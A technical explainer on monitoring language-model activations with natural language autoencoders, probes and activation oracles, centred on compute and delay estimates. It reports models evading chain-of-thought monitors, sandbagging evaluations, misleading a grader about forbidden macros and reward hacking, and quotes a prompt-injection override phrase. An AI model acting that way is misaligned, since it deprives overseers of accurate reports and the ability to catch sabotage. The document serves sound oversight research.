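# Live monitoring of language models through their activations: the cost of explanations, the efficiency needed, and what a tripwire can detect

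## Reading a model's activations while it runs

Live activation monitoring means inspecting a language model's internal numbers while people are using the model. It is meant to reveal problems that the visible text may not show, such as a planted instruction taking effect or signs that the model represents a conversation as a test. People cannot understand these numbers by reading them, but in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a method, the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), that translates them into short English texts. Whether an operator could read such texts live depends on the compute available, because the translating model writes a hundred tokens or more for every token it explains.

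Many recent models write out their reasoning, the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act, and operators can already use automated monitors to read it. But the written reasoning may leave out what the model represents internally. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in the LessWrong forum post *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehavior. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

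These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed inside ordinary-looking text. In a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as Sol did. This comparison is weaker than it looks if the flags depend on what the model writes down, because a less revealing chain of thought would also reduce them. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought. Activations are a natural candidate because a model must compute them to produce any token.

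### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model works on *tokens*, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. It converts each token into a list of numbers, or vector, called the token's *embedding*. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer draws in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the vector, which researchers call the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

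An *activation* is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. A token's place in the transcript is its *position*, and each position has one activation per layer. Even a small model produces many activations. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a safety classifier for model responses, uses a network of 0.8 billion parameters with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. A 1,000-token transcript therefore produces 24,000 activations, or about 25 million numbers, and the models that people want to monitor are far larger.

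These models are *causal*, meaning that the activation at a position depends only on that token and the ones before it. A monitor can therefore read position 300 as soon as the model has processed it, and later tokens won't change the reading. The activation also exists slightly before the next token does, because the model computes it as part of choosing that token.

Inference, the running of a trained model, has two phases. In the first, *prefill*, the model processes the entire input in parallel. *From Attention to Disaggregation* (2025), a survey of inference systems, describes how the model stores intermediate results for each token and layer in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. In the second, *decode*, the model generates its output one token at a time and reads the cache at every step. The activations for a user's message therefore all become available together,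 before the first word of the reply, while those for the reply become available one token at a time.

The phases also use hardware differently. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy with large matrix multiplications. Decode leaves them partly idle because the chip must load the model's weights from memory again for each token. This affects any monitor that is itself a language model. An NLA, for example, reads a brief prompt and then writes a paragraph, so it spends nearly all of its running time in decode, the slower phase.

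### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that squeezes its input through a narrow code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In an NLA the code is English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic with two models, both adapted from copies of the target model (the model under observation). The *verbalizer* takes an activation and writes a text about it, the *explanation*. The *reconstructor* receives that text alone and tries to produce the original activation again. One pass runs as follows:

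1. The operator runs the target model on a transcript and copies the activation at one position from one fixed layer *l*, usually about two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Software rescales the activation and inserts it into a fixed prompt, which asks for a description of the vector in four or five snippets of text. The prompt contains a placeholder token, and the activation takes the place of that token's embedding.
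3. The verbalizer writes the explanation, one token at a time. It sees nothing of the transcript except what the activation carries.
4. The reconstructor, which keeps only the target's first *l* layers, reads the explanation inside a second fixed prompt. A learned affine map (multiply by a matrix, then add a vector) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

Someone who only wants the text can stop after the third step. The verbalizer is sensitive to the rescaling in the second step. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest setting the length of the inserted vector at roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at that layer, which is much longer than an ordinary embedding. They guess that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers nearly unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The affine map is needed because, as Šekrst and Geld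 explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), the reconstructor's own activation is the state of a model that has just read a description. That state lies in a different region of the vector space from the state of a model reading the original text.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error. Write $h$ for an activation from layer *l*, $V$ for the verbalizer, $z$ for a text that it writes and $R(z)$ for the vector that the reconstructor makes of that text. The loss is the average squared distance between original and reconstruction:

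$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)}\left[\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

A raw distance is hard to judge, so researchers report the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE), which compares the loss with the error of a system that ignores its input and always returns the average activation $\bar h$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

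An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that constant guess, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1, so the denominator equals $1 - \lVert\bar h\rVert^2$. For example, if the average activation had length 0.6, the denominator would be 0.64, and a loss of 0.16 would give an FVE of 0.75. If the activations were more alike and their average had length 0.8, the denominator would be 0.36, and the same loss would give an FVE of 0.56. FVE figures from different layers, models or collections of text are therefore not directly comparable.

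Training cannot simply begin from two copies of the target, because a language model has never been given one of its own deep activations in place of a word, and the verbalizer would at first write nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin with a *warm start*. They cut text snippets off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list the features of the text that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone typically brings the FVE to about 0.3 or 0.4. Opus works only from the text, so its summaries are informed guesses, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases into the explanations.

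After the warm start, the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It writes texts for a batch of activations, and each text earns a higher reward the closer its reconstruction comes to the original activation. For the open models, the training compares a group of candidate texts for the same activation and shifts the verbalizer toward the better ones. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression on the same texts. A penalty for drifting from the warm-started style keeps the texts legible. The loss alone does not require legibility, and in early experiments without a warm start, some runs collapsed into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

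The NLAs for three Claude models ended with an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8. Anthropic also released NLAs for four open models, and *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) lists the layers they read: 20 in Qwen2.5-7B, 32 in Gemma-3-12B, 41 in Gemma-3-27B and 53 in Llama-3.3-70B. kitft's model card for the Qwen NLA, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752, measured on the training data. The recipe evidently works outside Anthropic too, at least by its own measure: *Qwen3.6-27B Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA)*, by a developer who goes by ceselder, reports a rise from 53% at the start of reinforcement learning to about 78% after 800 steps. However, FVE compares vectors, and Šekrst and Geld object that a text can identify an activation well enough to rebuild it without describing it truthfully. Explanations do contain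 false claims.

Torrielli and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B a message containing a film review followed by an attacker's command to ignore previous instructions. The explanation of the activations at the word "instructions" first describes the kind of document, "likely a chat or AI command pattern". It then interprets the surrounding text ("the response should ignore prior directives about format or scoring") and ends with the current phrase, "likely a command to discard prior instructions". The explanation from thirty tokens earlier, inside the review, has the same form but covers only the film and the likely next word.

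That attack was visible in the transcript, but explanations are more valuable when they reveal something that is not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a training episode in which Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had not. Its written output contained no reasoning about this, but the explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader. Activations can also contain information about text the model has not yet written. At the end of the first line of a rhyming couplet, explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations already mentioned "rabbit", the word the model went on to use at the end of the second line. When the researchers rewrote the explanation around a mouse and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction, the rhyme changed as intended about half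 the time, so the activation at that position had some effect on the later text.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles

A *probe* is an older and simpler tool that reads the same vectors. It is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score for one property, such as whether a request is harmful. It usually computes a single weighted sum of the activation $h$, $s = w \cdot h + b$, with weights $w$ and offset $b$ learned from labeled examples. Google has added probes to live deployments of its Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements of *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

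A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It is trained to reconstruct activations accurately using few directions, and the training objective doesn't measure whether a direction is meaningful. Researchers interpret and name a direction afterwards by examining the texts on which it is most active.

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about activations it receives as input. In the leading example in *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the target model has learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it, and the oracle names the word from the target's activations. An oracle needs a question, unlike a verbalizer, which describes whatever it finds.

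The choice among these tools depends largely on how much the operator knows in advance. A probe requires a chosen property and labeled examples of it, and each further property requires new training. It takes very little compute to run, and because it is so simple, it has little capacity to add something that the activation does not contain. An SAE can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but only in the terms of its fixed dictionary. An oracle can take a new question at any moment, but it may produce a plausible answer from cues in the question rather than from the activation.

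A language model that reads activations can also do too much of the reasoning itself. In an example from Anthropic, the target model represents several facts about a user but has not combined them, while the oracle combines them and reports that the user is Irish. A monitor that attributed this conclusion to the target would be mistaken. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a related problem, *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activation and answers from that text. Such an answer may be correct, but a monitor could get it with less computation by reading the transcript.

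### When the answer has to arrive

A monitor that would be excellent for one purpose may be useless for another, simply because its answer comes too late.

*Auditing after the fact* doesn't have to keep pace with the conversation. Investigators work from stored transcripts, can rerun the verbalizer on any passage that looks odd, and can check what they find by other means. Anthropic has used NLAs this way before releasing models. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or other languages, the explanations showed the model representing the user as a native speaker of the other language well before it switched. That led researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses. In a separate test on a model with an implanted hidden motive, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)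 reports that automated auditors without access to the training data identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one. The higher success rate is still low, but that is tolerable in an audit because the auditor can try again.

*Flagging during a conversation* requires the monitor to detect a problem early enough to prevent harm. The monitor can lag behind the target by seconds, or by minutes if the target is an agent on a long task, as long as the agent does nothing irreversible in the meantime. OpenAI runs roughly this kind of monitoring, using text, on all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". An activation monitor could feed the same process through a *tripwire*, a rule that triggers a review or a stop when a reading passes a threshold.

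*Blocking before output reaches the user* is the strictest case. An operator can screen the user's message at the end of prefill, when all of its activations are available and the reply has not begun. For the reply, the operator needs a verdict on each token before releasing it. The guard in *HaloGuard 2.0* is a separate model that reads the conversation as text. Its previous version wrote out its verdict as a label. Writing a label at every token of a reply would have multiplied the computation by the label's length, so the developers replaced the label with a weighted sum of the values in the guard's own final activation. One pass through the network now yields a verdict at every position.

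If a label of a few tokens is too long for this use, an explanation is much too long. By the time a verbalizer running at the target's speed has written a 130-token explanation, the target has written about 130 more tokens, and the user has already read them unless the operator held them back.

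## Calculating the cost of explaining every token

A verbalizer runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so the length of an explanation largely determines how much compute it takes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLAs on Claude models write about 500 tokens per activation. According to Torrielli and colleagues, the verbalizers that Anthropic released for open models write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150. An independent reproduction for a Gemma 4 model, *nanoNLA gemma4 rl*, also stops its explanations at 150 tokens.

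These lengths probably reflect how developers trained the verbalizers more than how much information an activation contains. The released models' average length is close to their maximum, which suggests that the cap often determines where an explanation ends. The warm start also affects length, because the prompt for its summaries set a limit of 150 to 200 words and their style persisted through later training.

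Explaining one activation takes 500 tokens, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to explain every token of a production reinforcement learning run. They also consider it impractical to explain every token of a single transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. That limit applies even to an auditor working from a stored copy with no deadline. Transcripts in Anthropic's production audits are often longer, so auditors must choose sections to read. In *Eliciting hidden knowledge from monitors with NLAs*, Bowkis and Africa (2026) call it infeasible to read explanations throughout an agent's run while it is in progress. Their experiments use eight evenly spaced positions per transcript.

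### The overhead formula

The compute needed for any monitor of this kind can be estimated from a common rule of thumb: running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. If the target has $N$ parameters and the transcript has $n$ positions, the target uses about $2Nn$ operations to process it. Input and output tokens count alike because the model processes each once.

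The monitor's cost depends on five quantities:

- $f$, the share of positions that it explains;
- $k$, the number of layers that it reads at each of those positions;
- $r$, the verbalizer's size divided by the target's;
- $L$, the number of tokens in an explanation;
- $P$, the number of prompt tokens that the verbalizer must process afresh for each explanation.

The monitor writes $fkn$ explanations. For each one the verbalizer processes $L + P$ tokens, at $2rN$ operations per token. Dividing the total by the target's own $2Nn$ gives

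$$\text{overhead} = \frac{fkn\,(L+P)\cdot 2rN}{2Nn} = f \times k \times r \times (L + P)$$

Both $n$ and $N$ cancel, so under these assumptions the overhead doesn't depend on the length of the transcript or the size of the target.

In Anthropic's design $r$ is 1, because the verbalizer has the same architecture as the target. Each verbalizer reads a single layer, so $k$ is normally 1 as well. Reading a second layer would double the overhead, but an operator might still want to do it. In the audit of the model implanted with a motive to exploit known errors in the reward models used for training, explanations from an NLA just before the network's midpoint mentioned those errors. Explanations from NLAs two thirds of the way through did not, although they often mentioned individual habits that the motive had caused.

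$P$ is small if the server keeps the start of the verbalizer's prompt in its key-value cache. This part is about 70 words of instructions, identical for every explanation, so the server needs to process it only once. It must process the inserted activation and everything after it each time, because the later tokens attend to the activation. In the published prompt, this remainder consists of the activation, a closing tag, a one-sentence request and the marker that opens the reply, roughly 15 tokens in total. Processing them adds 3% to the computation for a 500-token explanation and about 12% for a 130-token one. Without caching, $P$ would be around 100, which would add about three quarters to the computation for the shorter explanation.

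Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call full coverage impractical for a transcript of 10,000 tokens. If the verbalizer writes a 500-token explanation for each position, it writes 5 million tokens in total. For a target model with 70 billion parameters, this takes about $7 \times 10^{17}$ operations, compared with $1.4 \times 10^{15}$ for the target to process the transcript, so the monitor uses about 500 times the target's compute. With 130-token explanations, the total falls to 1.3 million tokens and the overhead to about 130 times.

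A training run uses more compute per token than generation alone, so explanations add proportionally less to it. Updating a model on a token takes about three times as many operations as running it, so generating a token and then training on it takes about four times as many as generating it alone. Explaining every token would then take about 125 times the whole run's compute, which is still far from practical, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say.

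The formula ignores attention, the step in which each token draws on earlier ones, and this can change the result noticeably because attention takes more computation as the preceding text grows. For a 70-billion-parameter target with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, attention adds about 9% to the target's operations in a 10,000-token transcript and nearly doubles them in a 100,000-token transcript. The verbalizer's context stays at a few hundred tokens, so its attention computation remains negligible. At 500 tokens per explanation, the overhead for the 100,000-token transcript therefore falls from about 500 times the target's computation to about 260 times. The relative overhead is lower for longer transcripts, but the number of explanations still grows with every token.

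The other simplification is saying "parameters" when only active parameters should enter $r$. Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, a design that activates only some of the weights for each token. Inkling, an open-weight model from the company Thinking Machines, has 975 billion parameters but uses 41 billion per token, according to the documentation of SGLang, a program for serving language models. A 27-billion-parameter verbalizer for Inkling, with every parameter active, would have an $r$ of about 0.66. Dividing by Inkling's total parameters instead would give about 0.03, understating the monitor's compute by a factor of more than twenty.

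A full copy of Inkling would also take up nearly 2 terabytes of memory at 16 bits per parameter, even though most of its parameters go unused for any given token. The Gemma 4 reproduction avoids a second full copy by training the verbalizer as an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights on top of the original model. Serving the target and the verbalizer from one set of base weights would save memory, but each explanation would still take about the same number of operations.

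### The cost of reading the explanations

People cannot read millions of explanations, so a monitor also needs a *judge*, usually another language model, to decide whether an explanation indicates a problem. Torrielli and colleagues give their judge one explanation and one question at a time, such as whether the text suggests that the model is lying, and it answers with a single word. Nearly all of the judge's work therefore lies in reading. Write $r_J$ for the judge's size relative to the target and $Q$ for the tokens of the question that it must process afresh. The combined cost is

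$$\text{overhead} = f \times k \times \left[\, r\,(L+P) + r_J\,(L+Q) \,\right]$$

Suppose the judge is a tenth of the target's size, the explanation has 500 tokens and the question 50. Reading these 550 tokens then takes the judge about as much computation as the target needs for 55. Added to the verbalizer's 500 or so, that is an increase of about 11%. A judge as large as the target would more than double the number of operations. Torrielli and colleagues put the question after the explanation, so a server has to process the question again every time. Putting the question first would reduce the computation slightly, because the server could cache it.

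Early evidence for very small judges is not encouraging. Bowkis and Africa gave explanations from coding-agent transcripts to a model with half a billion parameters and asked it to identify *reward hacking*, in which an agent satisfies a task's grader without doing the task as intended. The model performed at or near chance. On a sample of 200 transcripts, half of them hacks, larger models from the same family, up to 7 billion parameters, did better. A simple classifier trained on word counts succeeded on one of their datasets where the smallest language model had failed. Such a classifier takes very little compute to run, but it needs labeled examples, so it loses some of the advantage that explanations have over probes.

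Some operators may also want to check each explanation by running the reconstructor on it. Since the reconstructor usually has about two thirds of the target's layers, processing a 500-token explanation takes as much compute as running the target on about 330 tokens. Together, the verbalizer, the reconstructor and a small judge use nearly 900 times the target's compute when every token is explained.

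### Why the hardware bill can be higher still

Counting operations can understate the hardware time explanations need, because the verbalizer spends almost all its time in decode, which uses a chip less efficiently than prefill. A token the verbalizer writes can therefore occupy the hardware for longer than a token the target reads, even though both take the same number of operations.

Let $g$ be the chip time for a generated token divided by the chip time for an input token, and let $i$ be the share of the traffic that is input. Per token of traffic, the target needs $i + (1-i)g$ units of chip time. The verbalizer needs about $fkrLg$, if $P$ is ignored. The overhead in hardware time is then

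$$\text{time overhead} = \frac{f \times k \times r \times L \times g}{i + (1-i)\,g}$$

If all the traffic is output, $g$ cancels and the result equals the operation count. If all of it is input, the overhead is $g$ times larger. For example, with $g = 5$, 500-token explanations and full coverage, the overhead is about 830 times when half the traffic is input and about 1,800 times when 90% is. Input-heavy traffic is common where a model reads long documents or software tool output. An operator worried about injected instructions cannot exclude this text from monitoring, because an attacker would put them there.

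The true value of $g$ depends on the server. LMSYS (2026), the organization behind SGLang, reports up to 71,700 input tokens per second for Inkling on Nvidia's Blackwell hardware and 171 generated tokens per second for each user. Dividing the first number by the second would greatly overstate $g$, because the first is a total for the system and the second is for only one of the many users a server generates text for at once.

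That sharing is also the main way to reduce $g$. When a server advances many streams together in a *batch*, each load of the weights serves all of them. Verbalizers suit this well because their contexts are short and begin with the same instructions, so many streams fit into memory. With large enough batches, the total may come close to the operation count, but it would still be very large. In the biggest test so far, Torrielli and colleagues generated 4,705,657 explanations, or about 610 million tokens at the average length. At the input speed that LMSYS reports, a server could process 4.7 million positions, as many as there were explanations, in little more than a minute.

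### Delay

Buying more hardware solves the problem of volume but does much less to reduce delay. The verbalizer needs only the activation at one position to explain that position, so it can explain different positions in parallel. But it must generate the tokens of each explanation one at a time, because each token depends on those before it. An explanation of $L$ tokens therefore takes $L$ sequential steps, however many chips the operator owns.

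Suppose the target and the verbalizer generate tokens at the same speed. Each token the target writes produces a new activation and starts a new explanation, which finishes $L$ steps later. By then, $L$ more have started. A monitor that explains every position of one live stream must therefore run about $L$ verbalizer streams at once, and each explanation arrives about $L$ tokens late. For the Claude NLAs, that means 500 streams for a single conversation. If the monitor covers only a share $f$ of positions at $k$ layers, it needs about $fkL$ streams, but the delay stays the same.

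At 171 tokens per second, a 500-token explanation takes 2.9 seconds to generate and a 130-token one takes about 0.8 seconds. That is fast enough to flag a conversation, but too slow to screen each token before release.

With too few streams, the monitor falls steadily further behind. At the same speed, the target writes a 2,000-token reply in about 12 seconds, but one verbalizer stream would need 1 million steps, or more than an hour and a half, to explain every token. The operator would have to either skip most positions or use the explanations only for a later audit.

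Unlike output activations, input activations all arrive together, so a message of 10,000 tokens queues 10,000 explanations at once. With 500 streams, the monitor would finish them in 20 rounds of 2.9 seconds each, or just under a minute. If the operator wants to explain only a few positions, input is convenient because the reply has not yet begun. The operator could explain several positions in parallel and delay the reply by the length of one explanation plus the judge's brief running time. Most users would notice a three-second pause, but many services could accept it for a small share of risky requests.

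### What a probe costs by comparison

For an activation of 8,192 numbers, a probe's weighted sum takes 8,192 multiplications and about as many additions, or 16,384 operations in all. A 70-billion-parameter target needs about 140 billion operations for the same token. The probe's overhead is therefore

$$\frac{2 \times 8{,}192}{2 \times 70 \times 10^9} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{-7}$$

or about one ten-millionth of a forward pass. A 500-token explanation of the same activation takes more than 4 billion times as many operations as the probe.

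Running a thousand probes, each for a different property, on every position would add about 0.01% to the target's compute. Running all of them on each of 80 layers would add just under 1%. The probes also cause practically no delay, because their scores are ready before the target produces its next token.

A sparse autoencoder takes far more computation than a probe but much less than an explanation. It computes roughly one weighted sum per dictionary entry to find which directions are active. With 65,536 entries on the same target, the overhead is about 0.8%. These figures support Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' suggestion that sparse autoencoders or linear probes might scale to a production training run where NLAs cannot.

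At prices this low, collecting the activations may cost more than analyzing them, and the overhead formula omits the cost of collection. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* explains that serving programs such as SGLang owe their speed to optimizations that make activations harder to collect, but that running a very large model without such a program is too slow to be practical. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, modified SGLang itself. Moving the activations also takes bandwidth. One activation of 8,192 numbers occupies 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so a server handling 70,000 tokens per second would send out more than a gigabyte per second for each layer. A probe built into the server avoids most of this traffic because it returns only a single score.

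### The cost of training an NLA

Training is a fixed cost, so its share of the total shrinks as a live monitor covers more traffic. For Gemma-3-27B, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed 1.5 days on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, to raise the fraction of variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. This covers only the reinforcement learning. The warm start is extra and includes paying for a strong model to write the summaries. Anthropic counts training among the method's main expenses and says it is working on making NLAs cheaper.

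The fraction of variance explained grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps adds about the same amount. A monitor that reads several layers also needs a separate NLA for each layer.

An operator may not have to repeat all this every time the target changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between different fine-tuned versions of a model, although they did not study it carefully. Torrielli and colleagues tested transfer more directly by applying the released verbalizers, unchanged, to versions of the four open models that had been trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The explanations named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. A verbalizer can evidently remain useful after a small adaptation of its target, at least for one narrow behavior, but a new generation of the model would presumably need a new NLA.

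### How much cheaper explanation has to become

Turning the formula around shows what an operator can afford. For a given budget, the share of positions that the monitor can explain is

$$f = \frac{\text{overhead}}{k \times r \times (L+P)}$$

The table gives this share for three budgets, assuming one layer and a verbalizer the same size as the target. It excludes the uncached prompt and the judge.

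| Explanation length | 100% overhead | 10% overhead | 1% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 tokens | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) | 1 in 50,000 (0.002%) |
| 130 tokens | 1 in 130 (0.77%) | 1 in 1,300 (0.077%) | 1 in 13,000 (0.0077%) |
| 50 tokens | 1 in 50 (2%) | 1 in 500 (0.2%) | 1 in 5,000 (0.02%) |
| 1 token | every position | 1 in 10 (10%) | 1 in 100 (1%) |

Having a second copy of the target read each transcript once as text would add an overhead of 100%. This sets a demanding standard for an activation monitor, because a text monitor of that size is a strong alternative. For a transcript of 10,000 tokens, an overhead of 100% allows 20 explanations of 500 tokens or about 77 of 130 tokens. An overhead of 10% allows two of the longer explanations or seven of the shorter ones, and seven is close to the eight positions per transcript that Bowkis and Africa used. An overhead of 1%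 allows one 500-token explanation for every five such transcripts.

The row for a single token is optimistic because it leaves out the prompt. With 15 uncached prompt tokens, a one-token answer takes 16 units of compute, so a budget of 100% covers only one position in 16. The prompt hardly matters for long explanations, but a developer who shortens them drastically will also have to redesign the prompt, for instance by putting the activation at the end so that the tokens before it can be cached.

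Explaining every position within a 10% compute budget would require a 5,000-fold reduction in compute starting from 500-token explanations, or a 1,300-fold reduction starting from 130-token ones. No single change is likely to achieve this, but the factors in the formula multiply, so moderate savings in several of them produce a large reduction. For example, a verbalizer a tenth of the target's size that wrote 50 tokens would use a hundredth of the compute of the Claude NLAs. Running it on every position would still take about five times the target's compute, so a 10% budget would cover one position in 50.

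## Making each explanation cheaper

A developer can change each factor in the overhead formula, $f \times k \times r \times (L + P)$. The explanations can be shorter, the verbalizer can be smaller, and one explanation can cover several layers or positions. A monitor can also read a yes-or-no answer or a list of ranked concepts instead of free text. Researchers tested several of these changes in 2026, mostly on open models of about 8 billion parameters, while others are still proposals.

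### Writing shorter explanations

Standard NLA training doesn't reward brevity. A developer can encourage it by subtracting a small amount $\lambda$ from the verbalizer's reward for each token it writes. A text $z$ of $|z|$ tokens then earns its usual reconstruction reward minus $\lambda |z|$. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the verbalizer toward shorter texts, which reduces $L$.

An independent researcher trained several NLAs for Qwen3-8B this way. With $\lambda = 0.001$, the explanations had 28% fewer tokens than those of an NLA trained without the penalty, and the FVE was 0.007 higher, which may be noise. With $\lambda = 0.002$, the explanations were about 40% shorter and the FVE was 0.015 lower. With the heaviest penalty, $\lambda = 0.03$, the verbalizer usually repeated the last few words of the input and occasionally wrote nothing.

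These runs lasted only 250 steps of reinforcement learning, and explanations were still getting shorter at the two mild penalties, so longer training might shorten them further. The researcher had also left the reconstructor untrained by mistake, so it could not adapt to the verbalizers' terser style, although they could adapt to it. Repeating two of the penalties with the mistake fixed gave similar results. It is unclear how much of the reduction in length came from terser wording and how much from leaving things out.

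If the same proportions held for Anthropic's released verbalizers, a 130-token explanation would shrink to about 94 or 78 tokens. The reduction is worthwhile because it makes reconstruction only slightly worse, but explaining every token would still take about 93 to 109 times the target's compute, including about 15 uncached prompt tokens per explanation.

Condensing an explanation after the verbalizer has written it is a poor substitute for generating a shorter one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that compressing explanations to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, while paraphrasing them or translating them into French barely changed it. Condensing also saves none of the verbalizer's compute, although a judge would have less to read.

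### Why a good reconstruction can omit what matters

FVE weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, which has little to do with how much an overseer cares about it. Suppose a model's awareness of being tested accounts for 0.5% of the variance in its activations and is unrelated to the rest. A verbalizer that never mentioned this awareness would lose at most 0.005 of FVE. That is a third of the drop measured at $\lambda = 0.002$, so the explanations could stop mentioning it with almost no change in FVE.

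The words just before the current position, by contrast, are very useful for reconstruction but almost useless to a monitor that already has the transcript. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA that read 12 consecutive activations. Copying the text is evidently an efficient way to earn reward when few tokens are available, which would explain what the heaviest length penalty produced.

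Longer training can make explanations less informative. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3-8B answer math problems without written working and checked whether the explanations mentioned a plausible method. They also checked whether explanations of passages from old books revealed the period in which the author wrote. Scores on both tests rose over the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning and later declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations lose information useful to an auditor and gain information more useful for rebuilding the vector.

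*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites Anurin's finding that the released open-weight NLAs largely summarize their input. A developer who shortens explanations should therefore choose the length penalty by testing whether the explanations still reveal the problems the monitor is meant to catch, and use FVE as a secondary check.

### Ordering the text so that it can be cut off early

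If a verbalizer wrote the most important information first, a monitor could stop most explanations after a few words and continue only the interesting ones. With the existing order, however, stopping early would remove the part about the current phrase. Anthropic's warm-start prompt calls for features in order of their importance for predicting the next token, but with a description of the very end of the text last.

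Researchers discussing the length-penalty experiment proposed training a verbalizer to write from coarse to fine. The idea comes from *Matryoshka* sparse autoencoders, in which the first part of the dictionary has to give a usable reconstruction by itself and later parts add detail. A verbalizer could mark the end of each level of detail with a special separator token. If $z_j$ is the $j$-th segment and $z_{\le j}$ is all the text up to its end, the training loss for one explanation would be

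$$\sum_j \left[\, \lVert h - R(z_{\le j}) \rVert^2 + \lambda\, |z_j| \,\right]$$

The reconstructor would thus have to work from every partial text, and the verbalizer could use as many words as each level needs. Fixed cut-offs, such as 16 tokens, would be simpler, but some activations take more words to describe than others, and a rigid limit might lead the verbalizer to write cramped, unnatural text that only the reconstructor can use.

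If a monitor stopped 95% of explanations after 20 tokens and let the others run to 130, the average length would be $20 + 0.05 \times 110 = 25.5$ tokens, about a fifth of the full length. But the method is still only a proposal, and its loss function would still measure the importance of information by how much it helps reconstruct the activation. A sign of deception that explains little variance would therefore come late in the explanation, past the point where the monitor stopped it.

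### Asking a question instead of requesting a description

An activation oracle can reduce $L$ to a single token. Anthropic trains one by adding the target's activations to the oracle's own first-layer vectors at placeholder tokens in its prompt, then using supervised training to teach it to answer questions about them. Some questions are about how the target behaves under a hidden system prompt, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, and another model that has seen this prompt supplies the answers. Others are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, such as whether a text is positive in tone. The oracle also learns to predict the text before or after the activation's position, a task that can supply training data in bulk because it needs no human labels.

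After processing a yes-or-no question, the oracle has computed a score, or *logit*, for every token it might write next. The monitor only has to subtract the logit for "No" from the logit for "Yes". The oracle generates no text, so it does all its work in the more efficient prefill phase.

With $L$ this small, most of the compute goes to processing the prompt, and a useful prompt needs more than one activation. When *Building Better Activation Oracles* asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the answers scored 1.26 out of 5 given only the final activation and 2.10 given the last 50. Reading activations together can also reduce a monitor's overhead. An oracle that reads a transcript in separate blocks of 50 activations, with 15 further prompt tokens per block, processes 65 tokens for every 50 that the target does. If the oracle is as large as the target, it uses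 1.3 times the target's compute, compared with about 145 times for explaining every position in 130 tokens. Feeding it five layers instead of one, which gave a modest further gain in the same tests, would raise this to about 5.3 times. If the activations come before the question, the server can cache them, and each additional 20-token question adds 0.4 times the target's compute.

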